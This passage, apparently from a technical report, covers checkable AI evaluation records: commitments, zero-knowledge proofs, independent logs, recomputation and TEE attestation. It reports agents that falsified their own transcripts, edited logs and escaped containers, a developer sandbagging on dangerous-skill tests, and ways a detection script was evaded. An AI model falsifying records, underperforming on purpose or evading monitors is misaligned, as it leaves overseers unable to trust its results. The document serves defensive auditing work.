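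A developer can also reveal only part of a transcript. If the harness salts and hashes each step separately and combines the hashes in a small tree, the developer can show that the model called a tool and got a certain result while withholding the attack code it sent. However, some data should always be disclosed. The IETF standard forbids hiding anything a checker needs to judge whether the signed data are valid, such as the expiry date. For an evaluation record, the equivalent would include the manifest root, the number of attempts, and the token and time limits.

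### What unopened entries still reveal

Salts hide what the entries contain, but outsiders can still learn how many there are, when the harness wrote them and sometimes how long they are. An inclusion proof with ten hashes shows that the log has more than 512 entries. If the developer publishes a root after every attempt, observers can tell when the test ran, how long each attempt took and when something interrupted the test. El Khatabi lists record counts, delays and outages among the things a log can disclose even if no record is opened.

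Some designs reveal more than others. In the system from Bindschaedler and colleagues, each log record includes the tool's name and the time in readable form, even if the action is encrypted. Someone with only these records could see that a model had spent six hours using a network scanner.

File sizes can reveal the score even when the transcripts are encrypted. Suppose successful attempts end early and failed ones run to the token limit. Encryption barely changes a file's length, so a storage company holding the transcripts could get a good estimate of the number of successes by counting the short files. The developer can prevent this by padding every transcript to the same length before encrypting it. If each transcript is padded to 4 MB, the whole test would take up about 4 GB. Publishing roots at fixed times, even when there is nothing new, hides the timing of attempts.

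The IETF standard recommends hiding the number of entries by adding decoys, which are hashes of random data and look like any other entry. But in an evaluation log, a developer could refuse to open an embarrassing transcript by claiming it was a decoy. A safer decoy is a salted entry that contains the word "decoy". It looks the same from outside, but the developer can open it to prove what it is. The auditor can then insist that every entry counts as a transcript unless the developer opens it and shows that it is a decoy.

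To protect privacy, the standard also suggests issuing several copies of the same signed data with different salts, so that recipients cannot tell from matching hashes that they have the same data. This is sensible for an identity document, but recipients of an evaluation log need to compare roots to find out whether the developer has shown them different versions. With different salts, even honest copies would have different roots, so a developer should use one set of salts for everyone.

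### Proving a total without opening the results

A sample leaves more than nine hundred results unopened, so the auditor still has to trust the developer's total. Zero-knowledge proofs can remove the need for this trust. Suppose the developer reports T = 700 successes and wants to prove that the results in the log add up to this number. Let bᵢ be 1 if attempt i passed and 0 if it failed.

One way is to use Pedersen commitments, which anyone can add up without opening them. They rely on two public values, g and h, from a mathematical group in which nobody knows which power of g equals h. For each attempt, the developer picks a secret random number rᵢ and puts this commitment in the log next to the transcript:

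Cᵢ = g^(bᵢ) · h^(rᵢ)

Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the product of all 1,024 commitments is

C₁ · C₂ · … · C₁₀₂₄ = g^T · h^R

where R is the sum of the random numbers. The developer publishes T and R, and anyone can multiply the commitments and check the equation. Because each rᵢ is random, R reveals nothing about individual results. The developer could still cheat by committing to a value of 5 for one attempt, so it also has to supply a short zero-knowledge proof that each commitment contains either 0 or 1.

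Pedersen commitments hide the results permanently, but they bind the developer only while nobody can work out the relation between g and h. The group usually comes from an elliptic curve. A quantum computer could break the binding, and so might an advance like those that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping confidential, if it applies to these curves. The developer could then open the same commitments to a different total.

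STARKs, a family of proofs built mainly from hash functions, avoid this dependence and can also handle more complicated scores. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a program, zk-nlp-scoring, that uses a STARK to prove a score on standard measures of text quality. Someone checking the proof learns the score and can verify the calculation against the stated dataset without seeing the model's outputs. Balan and colleagues noted in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs had no widely adopted standard, so an auditor may have to use the developer's choice of software or write a checker for it.

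A proof of the total doesn't show that the individual results are correct. If the developer recorded 50 failures as passes, the proof will confirm the inflated total. It works best together with a random sample. Suppose the auditor opens 100 randomly chosen transcripts with their committed results, finds no errors, and would have recognised any false result. The auditor can then be 95% confident that at most 28 of the 1,024 results are wrong. If the proved total is 700, the true number of successes is between 672 and 728, with the same confidence.

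Proving that a hidden model produced the answers is a much larger task, because the proof has to cover the model's calculations, as in *zkLLMPoT* (2026). Bindschaedler and colleagues would also like operators to be able to prove things about single log entries, such as that an agent's action took place and complied with a policy, without disclosing the action, but they leave this to future work.

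### Fixing the model before revealing the tasks

Random sampling works because the developer has to fix the log before it learns which transcripts the auditor will read. It matters just as much whether the developer fixes the model before it sees the test questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) examines schemes in which a company keeps its model secret but proves to an auditor that it is accurate or fair. Typically, the auditor supplies test data, the company commits to a model, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that this model does well enough on the data. Customers can later check that their answers come from the same model.

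The certificate in such a scheme can be misleading even if each proof is valid. The proofs cover only the data the auditor supplied, and a company that saw those data before committing could have prepared a model that does well on them and badly on everything else. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that saves money by refusing claims. It could pass an accuracy audit and then use the certified model to refuse customers' valid claims.

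In the experiments, a model certified at over 99% accuracy on a known audit set scored under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Fairness audits failed in the same way. Models that treated men and women almost identically in the audit treated them almost as differently as possible afterwards. The company did not need to know the whole audit set, and common statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not reveal the problem.

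Most of these experiments used decision trees, small models that sort cases through a series of simple questions, although early results suggest that neural networks are vulnerable too. The figures don't show how large the gap would be for a language model. But a developer that knows the 256 tasks can train its model on them, or train it to fail them if it wants a low score on a dangerous skill. The hashes of the weights and tasks would match in both cases.

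Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three were vulnerable as described. The other three were not described in enough detail to tell, but their designers had suggested using public test data, which would make them vulnerable. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these schemes is not broken, but the schemes prove a narrower claim than an auditor needs.

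The remedy is to make the company commit to its model before the auditor draws the test data, and to draw them independently of the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues prove that a certificate then also applies to new data, within a margin that depends on the number of test items. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate and δ a tolerance. The auditor accepts the model if its error rate on n fresh items is at most t + δ. If the true error rate is above t + 2δ, the chance that the model passes anyway is at most

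2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 items and a tolerance of two percentage points, this is below 0.1%. Halving the tolerance to one point takes 40,000 items.

Tests of AI agents are much smaller. With 256 tasks, the tolerance has to be about 12 points to keep the chance below 0.1%. If the auditor wants a model that fails at most 10% of tasks, this formula guarantees only that a model that passes has a true failure rate below about 34%. Four attempts at each task don't improve the guarantee, because it depends on the number of independently drawn tasks. The formula is conservative, so a calculation for a particular test may give a narrower margin, but a few hundred tasks can't support a precise claim about how the model would do on other tasks.

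For the 256-task test, a safe order would be:

1. The auditor publishes a salted commitment to the tasks and the grading code.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, harness, system prompt and settings.
3. The auditor opens the tasks, and the test begins.

The auditor's commitment protects the developer by preventing the auditor from switching to harder tasks after seeing early results. The developer's commitment has to cover more than the weights, because a developer who could still edit the system prompt after reading the tasks could put the answers there. The timestamps on the two commitments let outsiders confirm the order.

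This remedy doesn't work for every kind of certificate. One of the vulnerable schemes proves that a company trained its model with a method that protects the privacy of people in the training data. Fresh test items from an auditor would not help there, because the company chooses the training data itself. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, but they leave an efficient version to later research.

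The remedy also makes testing more work, because the developer knows the tasks once the test begins. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses public test data or reuses data that the company has largely seen. An auditor who tests a new version every month would therefore need new tasks every month, and a good agent task can take an expert days to write. Generating task details from a randomness beacon takes less work, but the developer must commit to the model before the beacon publishes its value. The developer can still practise on tasks from the same generator, so the score measures how well the model handles that type of task and may overstate its ability on others.

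## False entries and who writes the log

The sampling method in the previous section assumes that an auditor who opens a false transcript will recognise it as false, and hashes don't help the auditor do that. In the earlier programming transcript, the model edits the tests so that they always pass. If the harness never logs that edit, the hash chain goes directly from the failing tests to the passing ones, and every hash is correct. A hash chain or signature that the log's writer computes shows only that the log has not changed since it was written.

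In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave aider, an open-source programming assistant, a hash chain over its own transcript and then made it falsify the transcript as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In 14 others, it added a statement, which the model never wrote, that the model had rerun all the tests and they had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a log that the researchers kept outside the harness exposed the falsehood each time.

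Harnesses in public use offer even less protection than the hash chain added to aider. Dai and colleagues had a language model search the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a log that outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Neither that model nor one from another company found any. Three frameworks kept append-only logs, but each wrote its own. Proposed designs often have the same gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder for AI agents protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

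### Tool calls missing from unmodified software

A harness can also produce a misleading transcript when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or adds an unrecognised argument, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again. It saves neither the rejected reply nor the new prompt.

Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released, with GPT-5.5 as the model. The transcripts omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 of the 28 transcripts lacked at least one. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 had an unrecognised argument, and two remain unexplained. Every entry in these transcripts is true, and each transcript reads as if it were complete.

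Because of such gaps, a safety test that counts how often a model tries a forbidden command will miss attempts that the harness rejected for their format. Rejected replies also use up the model's token budget, so a model may fail for a reason that its transcript doesn't show.

The size of the gap depends on the model as well as the harness. With Claude Sonnet 5, only four of SWE-agent's 28 transcripts were misleading. A developer who has checked a harness with one model therefore can't assume it logs another model's calls correctly.

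### How well readers detect false transcripts

The aider and SWE-agent runs belong to a larger experiment with five harnesses and 14 programming tasks, each with a seven-minute limit. Eight tasks recreate faults from real software incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of bugs. Each harness was run twice on each task with Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro, for a total of 140 runs per model. The experiment also included 84 GPT-5.5 runs across three of the harnesses, and 56 more were added later with the other two.

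To test whether readers notice false entries, Dai and colleagues made altered copies of 115 transcripts from the Claude runs. Each copy had one entry removed, rewritten (such as a failed test reported as passed) or invented. They refined the changes until a Claude model that saw both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than by chance. The readers then judged one version at a time.

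| Reader | Altered transcripts flagged | Unaltered transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three human readers | 37% | 10% |

Suppose 40 of the 1,024 transcripts from the 256-task test are altered, and an auditor has Claude Sonnet 5 read the random sample of 100. The sample will contain about four altered transcripts. At the rates in the table, the model will flag two of them, along with five unaltered ones. The auditor will not be able to tell from the text alone which of the seven flagged transcripts are altered.

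The same models named the fault in the program in 74% to 91% of runs when they saw the transcripts, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But they overestimated the strength of their evidence. Claude reported that 87% of the passages it cited rested on more than the tested model's own words, but a mechanical check found 69%. For Gemini, the figures were 96% and 41%. Even the mechanical check was lenient, because it counted tool output that the harness itself had saved.

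The wording of the auditor's question also affects what it detects. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude what had happened in the 14 aider runs with the invented statement, it quoted the statement as the model's own report every time. When they asked whether each transcript was a faithful account, it flagged all 14, because the statement described a test run for which there was no output. The direct question did not help with missing replies, as Claude flagged seven of the 14 transcripts that lacked one and five of 13 honest ones. A stronger model might notice more, but no reader can detect an omission from the transcript alone if it leaves no inconsistency.

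### Comparing two records of the same run

Detecting such omissions takes an independent record, which is an account of the run that the harness did not write. Every harness has to call the model and act on the computer where the task takes place, so Dai and colleagues logged the run at both of these boundaries:

1. At the model boundary, a proxy (a program that relays traffic) logs every request from the harness and every reply from the model.
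2. At the environment boundary, another program logs every process that starts and every file that changes. It also logs exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they finish, with 0 normally meaning success.
3. A further process copies the harness's transcript as it grows, so that later edits to the file show up.
4. The logs go into a hash-chained database outside the harness, and a public service timestamps the latest hash.
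5. After the run, a script splits the transcript into units. A unit is a piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool.
6. The script looks in the transcript for every unit that crossed the model boundary. Any that it can't find are omissions.
7. It then looks in the independent record for every unit in the transcript. Any that it can't find are inventions or rewrites.

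If the harness leaves out the entry recording the model's edit to the tests, step 6 finds the model's tool call in the proxy's log and reports it as missing from the transcript. The environment log also shows that the test file changed. If the harness replaces the entry with an entry for a harmless edit, step 7 reports that the model never requested the harmless edit.

The script needs to check in both directions. In an early trial on the 115 altered transcripts, it found 98 of the changes. Of the 17 it missed, 15 were in SWE-agent transcripts, where it had checked only for omissions.

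The script matches text, so it doesn't depend on a reader's judgement. It needs a short list of exemptions for text that harnesses legitimately write without passing it through the model, such as a final status message. Dai and colleagues define each exemption by where the text sits in the file's structure, because someone could word a false entry to fit an exemption based on content.

The method adds little overhead. The main program has about 230 lines, and each transcript format needs 15 to 26 more. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The independent record has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the transcripts, although the prototype stored 2.78 times as much because it kept a new copy each time a harness rewrote its file. For the 256-task test, which has about 1 GB of transcripts, the record would take up between 1.1 and 2.8 GB.

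The harness must not be able to bypass the proxy or write false entries into the independent record. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the proxy was the harness's only outside connection, and the database prevented the harness from writing entries under the environment logger's name.

Such confinement can change the test. In one confined trial, aider could not download its list of model settings, so it fell back to a limit of 4,096 output tokens instead of 128,000. Seven runs ended after a single call. The researchers set that trial aside and repeated it with the right limit. Testers can catch this kind of fault by comparing the requests in the proxy's log with the settings in the manifest.

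### Results on new transcripts

An auditor has no original to compare with and must use rules that existed before the transcript arrived. The table shows how the script did when it read one unfamiliar transcript at a time. The last column counts unaltered transcripts in which the script wrongly reported an invented or rewritten entry.

| Runs | Changes found | Unaltered transcripts wrongly flagged |
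|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm figure for the DeepSeek runs is too favourable because Dai and colleagues added some exemptions after reading those transcripts. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the script flagged 37 of the 115. They fixed every rule and exemption before the first GPT-5.5 run, so the GPT-5.5 results are better evidence. The script also flagged all 199 unaltered transcripts when the researchers compared them with the independent record of a different task, so loose rules do not explain why it left honest transcripts unflagged.

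Even so, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 2%, since the study found none in only 140 transcripts. At that rate, a test with 1,024 attempts would produce around 20 false alarms. All the runs were short and used one research team's system. A test that lasts for days will have more crashes, and a harness may shorten a long conversation to fit the model's limits. Shortening already caused mismatches in this study because the harness cline abbreviated long file contents when saving them. As a result, the script reported missing text in six of cline's 28 unaltered GPT-5.5 transcripts. Someone has to check such reports before treating them as evidence of tampering.

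In one of the two misses in the 84-run test, the researchers had changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so the proxy has no copy. This gap matters for scoring because the last output in a programming test often shows whether the attempt succeeded. The environment log records only the process's exit code, not its output, but the exit code is enough to reveal a failed test that the transcript reports as passed. The developer can also save the final files so that an auditor can rerun the tests.

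Dai and colleagues then gave a DeepSeek model the rules, the exemptions and the independent record, and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 transcripts without detection. The script caught all 65 entries that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same run, because it checked only that the sentence occurred somewhere in the independent record. A cheating harness could therefore repeat an earlier "all tests passed" after a later failure. A stricter script, which lets each logged unit match only one unit in the transcript, caught all 50 attempts in the second round after a one-line repair. It also wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered cline transcripts.

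### A harness that misleads the model too

The proxy can't expose a false test result if the harness sends the same false result to the model. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with another harness, mini-swe-agent. They added code that changed the output to a pass whenever the task's main test failed, before the output reached the model or the transcript. The proxy's record and the transcript therefore contained the same false result.

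The environment log still contained the real exit code. In 11 of 14 runs, the added code had a failing result to change, and comparing exit codes exposed all 11. The comparison raised no false alarms on 14 ordinary runs.

In two of the 14 runs, the fault was still there at the end. Claude, one of the readers, correctly reported this for both runs when it had only the transcript. When it also had the independent record, it wrongly reported that the model had fixed the fault in both. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, but the auditor should run the mechanical comparison first and give any mismatches to the reader along with the logs.

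### Models that alter their own transcripts

The model under test can also produce false entries. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and that many looked for ways to tamper with the transcripts. OpenAI was not running such a check.

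At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) contained falsified tool calls, meaning that the transcript showed a command or output that did not match what had happened. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique. It found no agent that had used falsified calls on a large scale, but it could not rule out subtler cases.

Agents also edited log files they could reach inside their own containers. The edits did not affect the transcripts that METR read, because OpenAI had logged those through a separate mechanism. If an evaluator's only log had been among the files the agents could reach, they could have altered it.

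The falsified calls are harder to prevent. The logging software recorded what it received, but the agent had already interfered with the result. A proxy at the model boundary would have logged the same false output. A log of the processes that ran could expose the mismatch, if the agent couldn't alter that log too. Some of these agents had escaped their containers into the surrounding virtual machine, so a logger on that machine might not have been safe. For models with strong hacking skills, the environment log should go to a separate machine as the run proceeds.

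The investigation also shows the limits of using AI to read transcripts. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, to read them. Its search for falsified calls missed several cases that METR found in other ways.

### When one company controls both records

Two records are useful only if the party under suspicion can't write both. Dai and colleagues designed their experiments around an untrusted harness and assumed that the operator, who runs the test system, is honest. An operator can falsify the transcript and then change the independent record to match. Regularly sending the independent record's latest hash to an outside anchor would prevent later changes, but the operator could still write two matching false accounts from the start.

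When the operator uses another company's model, that company may have its own copy of each call. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the proxy's log byte for byte, and the script produced the same findings from either source. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Those copies all matched, but the log entries for the other 158 calls could not be checked against the provider's copies.

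An auditor should obtain the copies directly from the provider, since an operator who passes them on could alter them. The auditor should also ask early, because a provider may have deleted its copies of a March test by November. The researchers collected the 708 copies within 24 hours. Provider copies record only what the model received and returned. They would not have exposed the false test results that mini-swe-agent sent to the model, because the provider received the same false text.

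A developer that tests its own model is both operator and provider, so its stored copies are not independent. Comparing them with the transcripts can still reveal software faults, such as SWE-agent's missing calls, and tampering by an employee with access to only one of the systems. It can't reveal false records if the developer made them match in both.

METR faced this problem at OpenAI. The company supplied the transcripts and attested that it had not redacted them. The investigators checked the transcripts for completeness against the improvised message board on which the agents had coordinated the attack. They took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They estimated that the agents in the transcripts had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. However, many transcripts were missing small parts, partly because containers had reset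 during the runs, so the transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The comparison was a good test for accidental gaps but a weaker one for deliberate omissions, because OpenAI had supplied both sets of files.

The developer can give up control of one record by letting an outside evaluator run the harness, the proxy and the task environment on the evaluator's machines. The model's replies then go directly to the evaluator, and the developer can't edit the evaluator's copy. The weights can stay with the developer, because the evaluator needs only network access to the model. But the developer has to show the evaluator every prompt and reply, including any dangerous ones.

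Outside services can provide a narrower kind of evidence. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that when a service receives a request from an agent, it should sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge such a receipt, even with full control of the agent's software. These receipts would help in a test where the model sends emails or uses commercial websites, but would add little in a closed environment where the developer runs every service itself.

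Readers of a published score can't judge any of this unless they know who wrote each record. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it names the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them. It must also specify in advance how those records will determine whether it is true. In a constructed example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's own log shows a confirmation for one email, but the separate server that issues approvals has no record of approving it. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the claim.

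Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts, which would work for evaluation records too. Suppose a developer states that all 1,024 transcripts match an outside evaluator's log. One confirmed false entry contradicts the statement, even if other logs are missing. The statement is supported only if the evaluator's log covers every attempt and every transcript matches. If the evaluator's proxy was down during 60 attempts and the other 964 match, the statement is undecidable, and the auditor should report which 60 attempts have no independent record.

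## Showing that the committed model produced the recorded results

An engineer could point the harness at a weaker model, so the transcripts may come from the wrong model even if the manifest for the 256-task test gives the right hash for the one-terabyte model and nobody has altered any of the 1,024 transcripts. The proxy's independent record would not reveal the switch, because the proxy logs whatever replies it receives. To link the weights to the replies, an auditor needs evidence about the computation itself. The auditor can repeat part of it, rely on a TEE to attest to it, or ask the developer for a cryptographic proof.

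### Rerunning a sample of replies

Recomputation is the simplest of these methods:

1. The developer commits to the weights and to the transcripts, including the random seed behind each reply.
2. The auditor loads the weights onto a machine that the developer does not control and checks their hash.
3. The auditor picks replies at random from the transcripts.
4. For each reply, the auditor gives the model the recorded prompt followed by the recorded reply, and works out which token (a word or part of a word) the model would have chosen at each position.
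5. The auditor compares these choices with the recorded tokens.

Step 4 takes less time than generating the reply again, because a model can process existing text in parallel. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) puts the speedup at three to ten times. The sample can also be small. If 10% of the replies came from another model, a random sample of 44 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

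In a test of an agent, the auditor does not have to rebuild the test environment, because the tool outputs were part of the model's input and the auditor can copy them from the transcript. Recomputation takes these outputs as given, so it can't expose a false one, and the auditor still needs a separate log of the environment.

Access to the model is the main obstacle. One terabyte of weights needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and few developers will give their most valuable files to an outsider. Rinberg and colleagues propose a separate verification server with isolated hardware and software, which can be slower but more secure than the servers that answer users. If that server is on the developer's premises, the auditor has to make sure the developer's staff can't interfere with it.

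### Why identical inputs can give different tokens

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server then selects one. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most likely token. At higher temperatures it selects at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the seed should get the same tokens. In practice, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out, replies vary even at a temperature of zero, both on commercial services and on a user's own hardware. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that four of 20 repeated GPU runs, all with the same model and input, failed to match the original token for token.

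The main cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits, and round after each addition. The order of the additions therefore affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

because the numbers that the computer can store near 100 million are eight apart. A model adds thousands of products to get a single internal value, and a GPU divides each sum among many small processors. How it does so depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, which is the number of requests that the server handles together. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) lists all three as reasons for diverging replies. A stranger's request that happens to reach the server at the same moment can thus change the rounding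 in an evaluation.

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, but some change which token is selected. In one common sampling method, the server derives a number u between 0 and 1 from the seed and the token's position, then adds up the tokens' probabilities one by one and selects the token at which the total exceeds u. Suppose u is 0.62003 and the total after the second token is 0.62001. The server selects the third token. If rounding raises the total to 0.62004, it selects the second instead. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two replies may have little in common from then on.

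Mixture-of-experts models make this problem worse. They send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones. The token then passes through different weights, which can change the result by much more than the rounding did. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting that the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, lists expert routing among the obstacles to recomputation.

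### Exact and approximate matching

An auditor can get identical output by recreating the original conditions. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the developer needs to record five things:

- the exact model of GPU
- the weights in the format that the server used
- the way the server divided the work among GPUs, separately for reading prompts and for generating replies
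- the versions of all software, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

On NVIDIA hardware, an auditor with this information can reproduce the output to the last bit, and the developer doesn't have to slow the server down. The software must avoid floating-point atomic operations, which add numbers in whatever order the processors finish. A manifest can hold everything in the list except the batch sizes, which the server has to log during the test as one whole number per step.

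Other systems remove some of these conditions. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the layout of each batch, so that the model's raw outputs for one request don't depend on the other requests in the batch, but only within one unchanged installation. ReproFuse, the system in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, gives identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, but so far only for a model's linear layers. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses whole numbers throughout, so the order of addition doesn't change the result. A model with half a billion parameters produced the same output hash on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server processor. The larger OLMoE-1B-7B gave the same result on six machines as on one. The developer has to adopt such a system before the test, because none of them can make an old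 transcript reproducible.

For ordinary servers, the auditor can allow some mismatches and check whether there are too many. Token-DiFR, one of two methods in *DiFR* (2025), compares each recorded token with the token the auditor's copy of the model selects from the same seed. An honest transcript occasionally differs where the top candidates are nearly tied. A transcript from another model, or from a more heavily quantised copy, differs more often and by wider margins. Token-DiFR reliably detects wrong configurations from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, but the result applies to the whole batch, not to any single reply. Large changes can be detected with fewer tokens, and Rinberg and colleagues report that the method separates a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300.

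The other method, Activation-DiFR, has the server save a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values during the run. It can detect minor quantisation errors from a single token and doesn't need the seed. But Rinberg and colleagues warn that a matching fingerprint shows only that a reply is consistent with the model, not that the model generated it. A developer who wanted a low score could write a wrong answer by hand, run the committed model over it and save the resulting fingerprint, which would pass the check.

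Checking the seed as well makes this much harder, because the seed would have to select the wrong answer. The developer could still try thousands of seeds and keep one that selects a suitable answer. To prevent this, the manifest should state in advance how to derive every seed from a randomness beacon.

### Attesting to a test inside a TEE

An auditor who can't have the weights may accept an attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol in which neither the auditor nor the developer has to show its files to the other:

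1. The TEE starts from a public software image and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. Its hardware signs an attestation that covers the image and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each compare the attestation with the published image and check the hardware maker's signature.
3. The developer encrypts the weights for the TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test code and the dataset.
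4. The TEE decrypts the files, hashes them and runs the test code on the model in a sandbox, so that malicious code in either party's files can't tamper with the rest of the TEE.
5. The TEE signs a second attestation that contains the hashes of the model, the test code and the data, together with the result. The parties publish it in a transparency log.

A regulator can compare the model hash in the attestation with the one in the developer's manifest. If they match and the TEE is sound, the committed weights produced that result. The published version of the protocol outputs a single overall score. For a record with 1,024 transcripts, the test code could also build the Merkle tree inside the TEE and output its root with the score, so that the attestation covers each transcript.

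The protocol also has an optional first stage for quantised models. A TEE receives the full weights, quantises them and attests that the smaller file came from the larger one. This lets customers and regulators link the two files, which they couldn't do from the hashes alone.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, using only CPUs. They ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic requests. For comparison, they ran the same copy on a CPU without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

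| | Processor, in an enclave | Processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that compares the GPU with a processor outside an enclave, and using the enclave multiplies the cost by another 2.2. Most of the extra cost thus came from not using a GPU. If the 1,024 attempts in the 256-task test produced 20,000 tokens each, the enclave would need about 129 days and the GPU 28 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect that TEEs with GPU support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

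Everyone who relies on the attestation has to trust the hardware maker. Song (2026) proposes a cryptographic alternative in *FlashProve-Next*, objecting that a TEE only moves trust to the maker's master keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to eavesdropping. Song adds that these attestations don't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which is a serious gap for a developer like Anthropic that runs its models on both. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on TEEs from several makers, so each reader can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one of them could then leak the weights or the questions.

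The attestation also doesn't cover settings that the TEE failed to measure, as in the WhatsApp audit. It needs the same long-term care as a timestamp token, because TEE makers commonly sign with ECDSA. An auditor checking an old attestation needs to know which software its hashes refer to. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how commercial services publish hashes of the software built from public source code, while public logs keep the attestations, so an auditor can still find out what ran on a given day.

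### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

Google DeepMind worked with four outside organisations to run the first such test of a proprietary frontier-class model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the smaller Gemini models. It ran on GPUs inside Confidential Space, Google Cloud's service for shared work in TEEs.

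OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, an auditing organisation, tested the model with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own unreleased prompts. Each side used PySyft, OpenMined's free software, to submit and approve code and files. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used the software with GPT-2 and a public biology dataset, so there was nothing secret to protect.

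The pilot addressed a weakness of outside testing. An evaluator who sends prompts through a developer's ordinary interface reveals them to the developer, who can then prepare later models for them. This can also happen in the certification schemes that Luck and colleagues examined.

The pilot is less useful as a public record. Neither announcement includes a hash of the model or the prompts, or an attestation that outsiders could check. Both refer readers to a joint technical report for details. From the announcements alone, a reader can learn that the two sides kept their secrets from each other, but can't verify which version of the weights was tested or link it to the Gemini model that customers use. The evaluators also relied on Google for both the model and the cloud. Hardware attestation reduces that dependence, but the evaluators still had to trust that the TEE would withstand tampering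 by the company that owned the machine.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware maker. In 2024, South and colleagues proposed such proofs for evaluations, which let a developer prove that a model's weights achieved a stated score on a given dataset without revealing the weights. A year later, Schnabl and colleagues still considered this approach orders of magnitude slower than TEEs.

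These proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose that the developer claims that AB = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Multiplying A by B in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

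A(Br) = Cr

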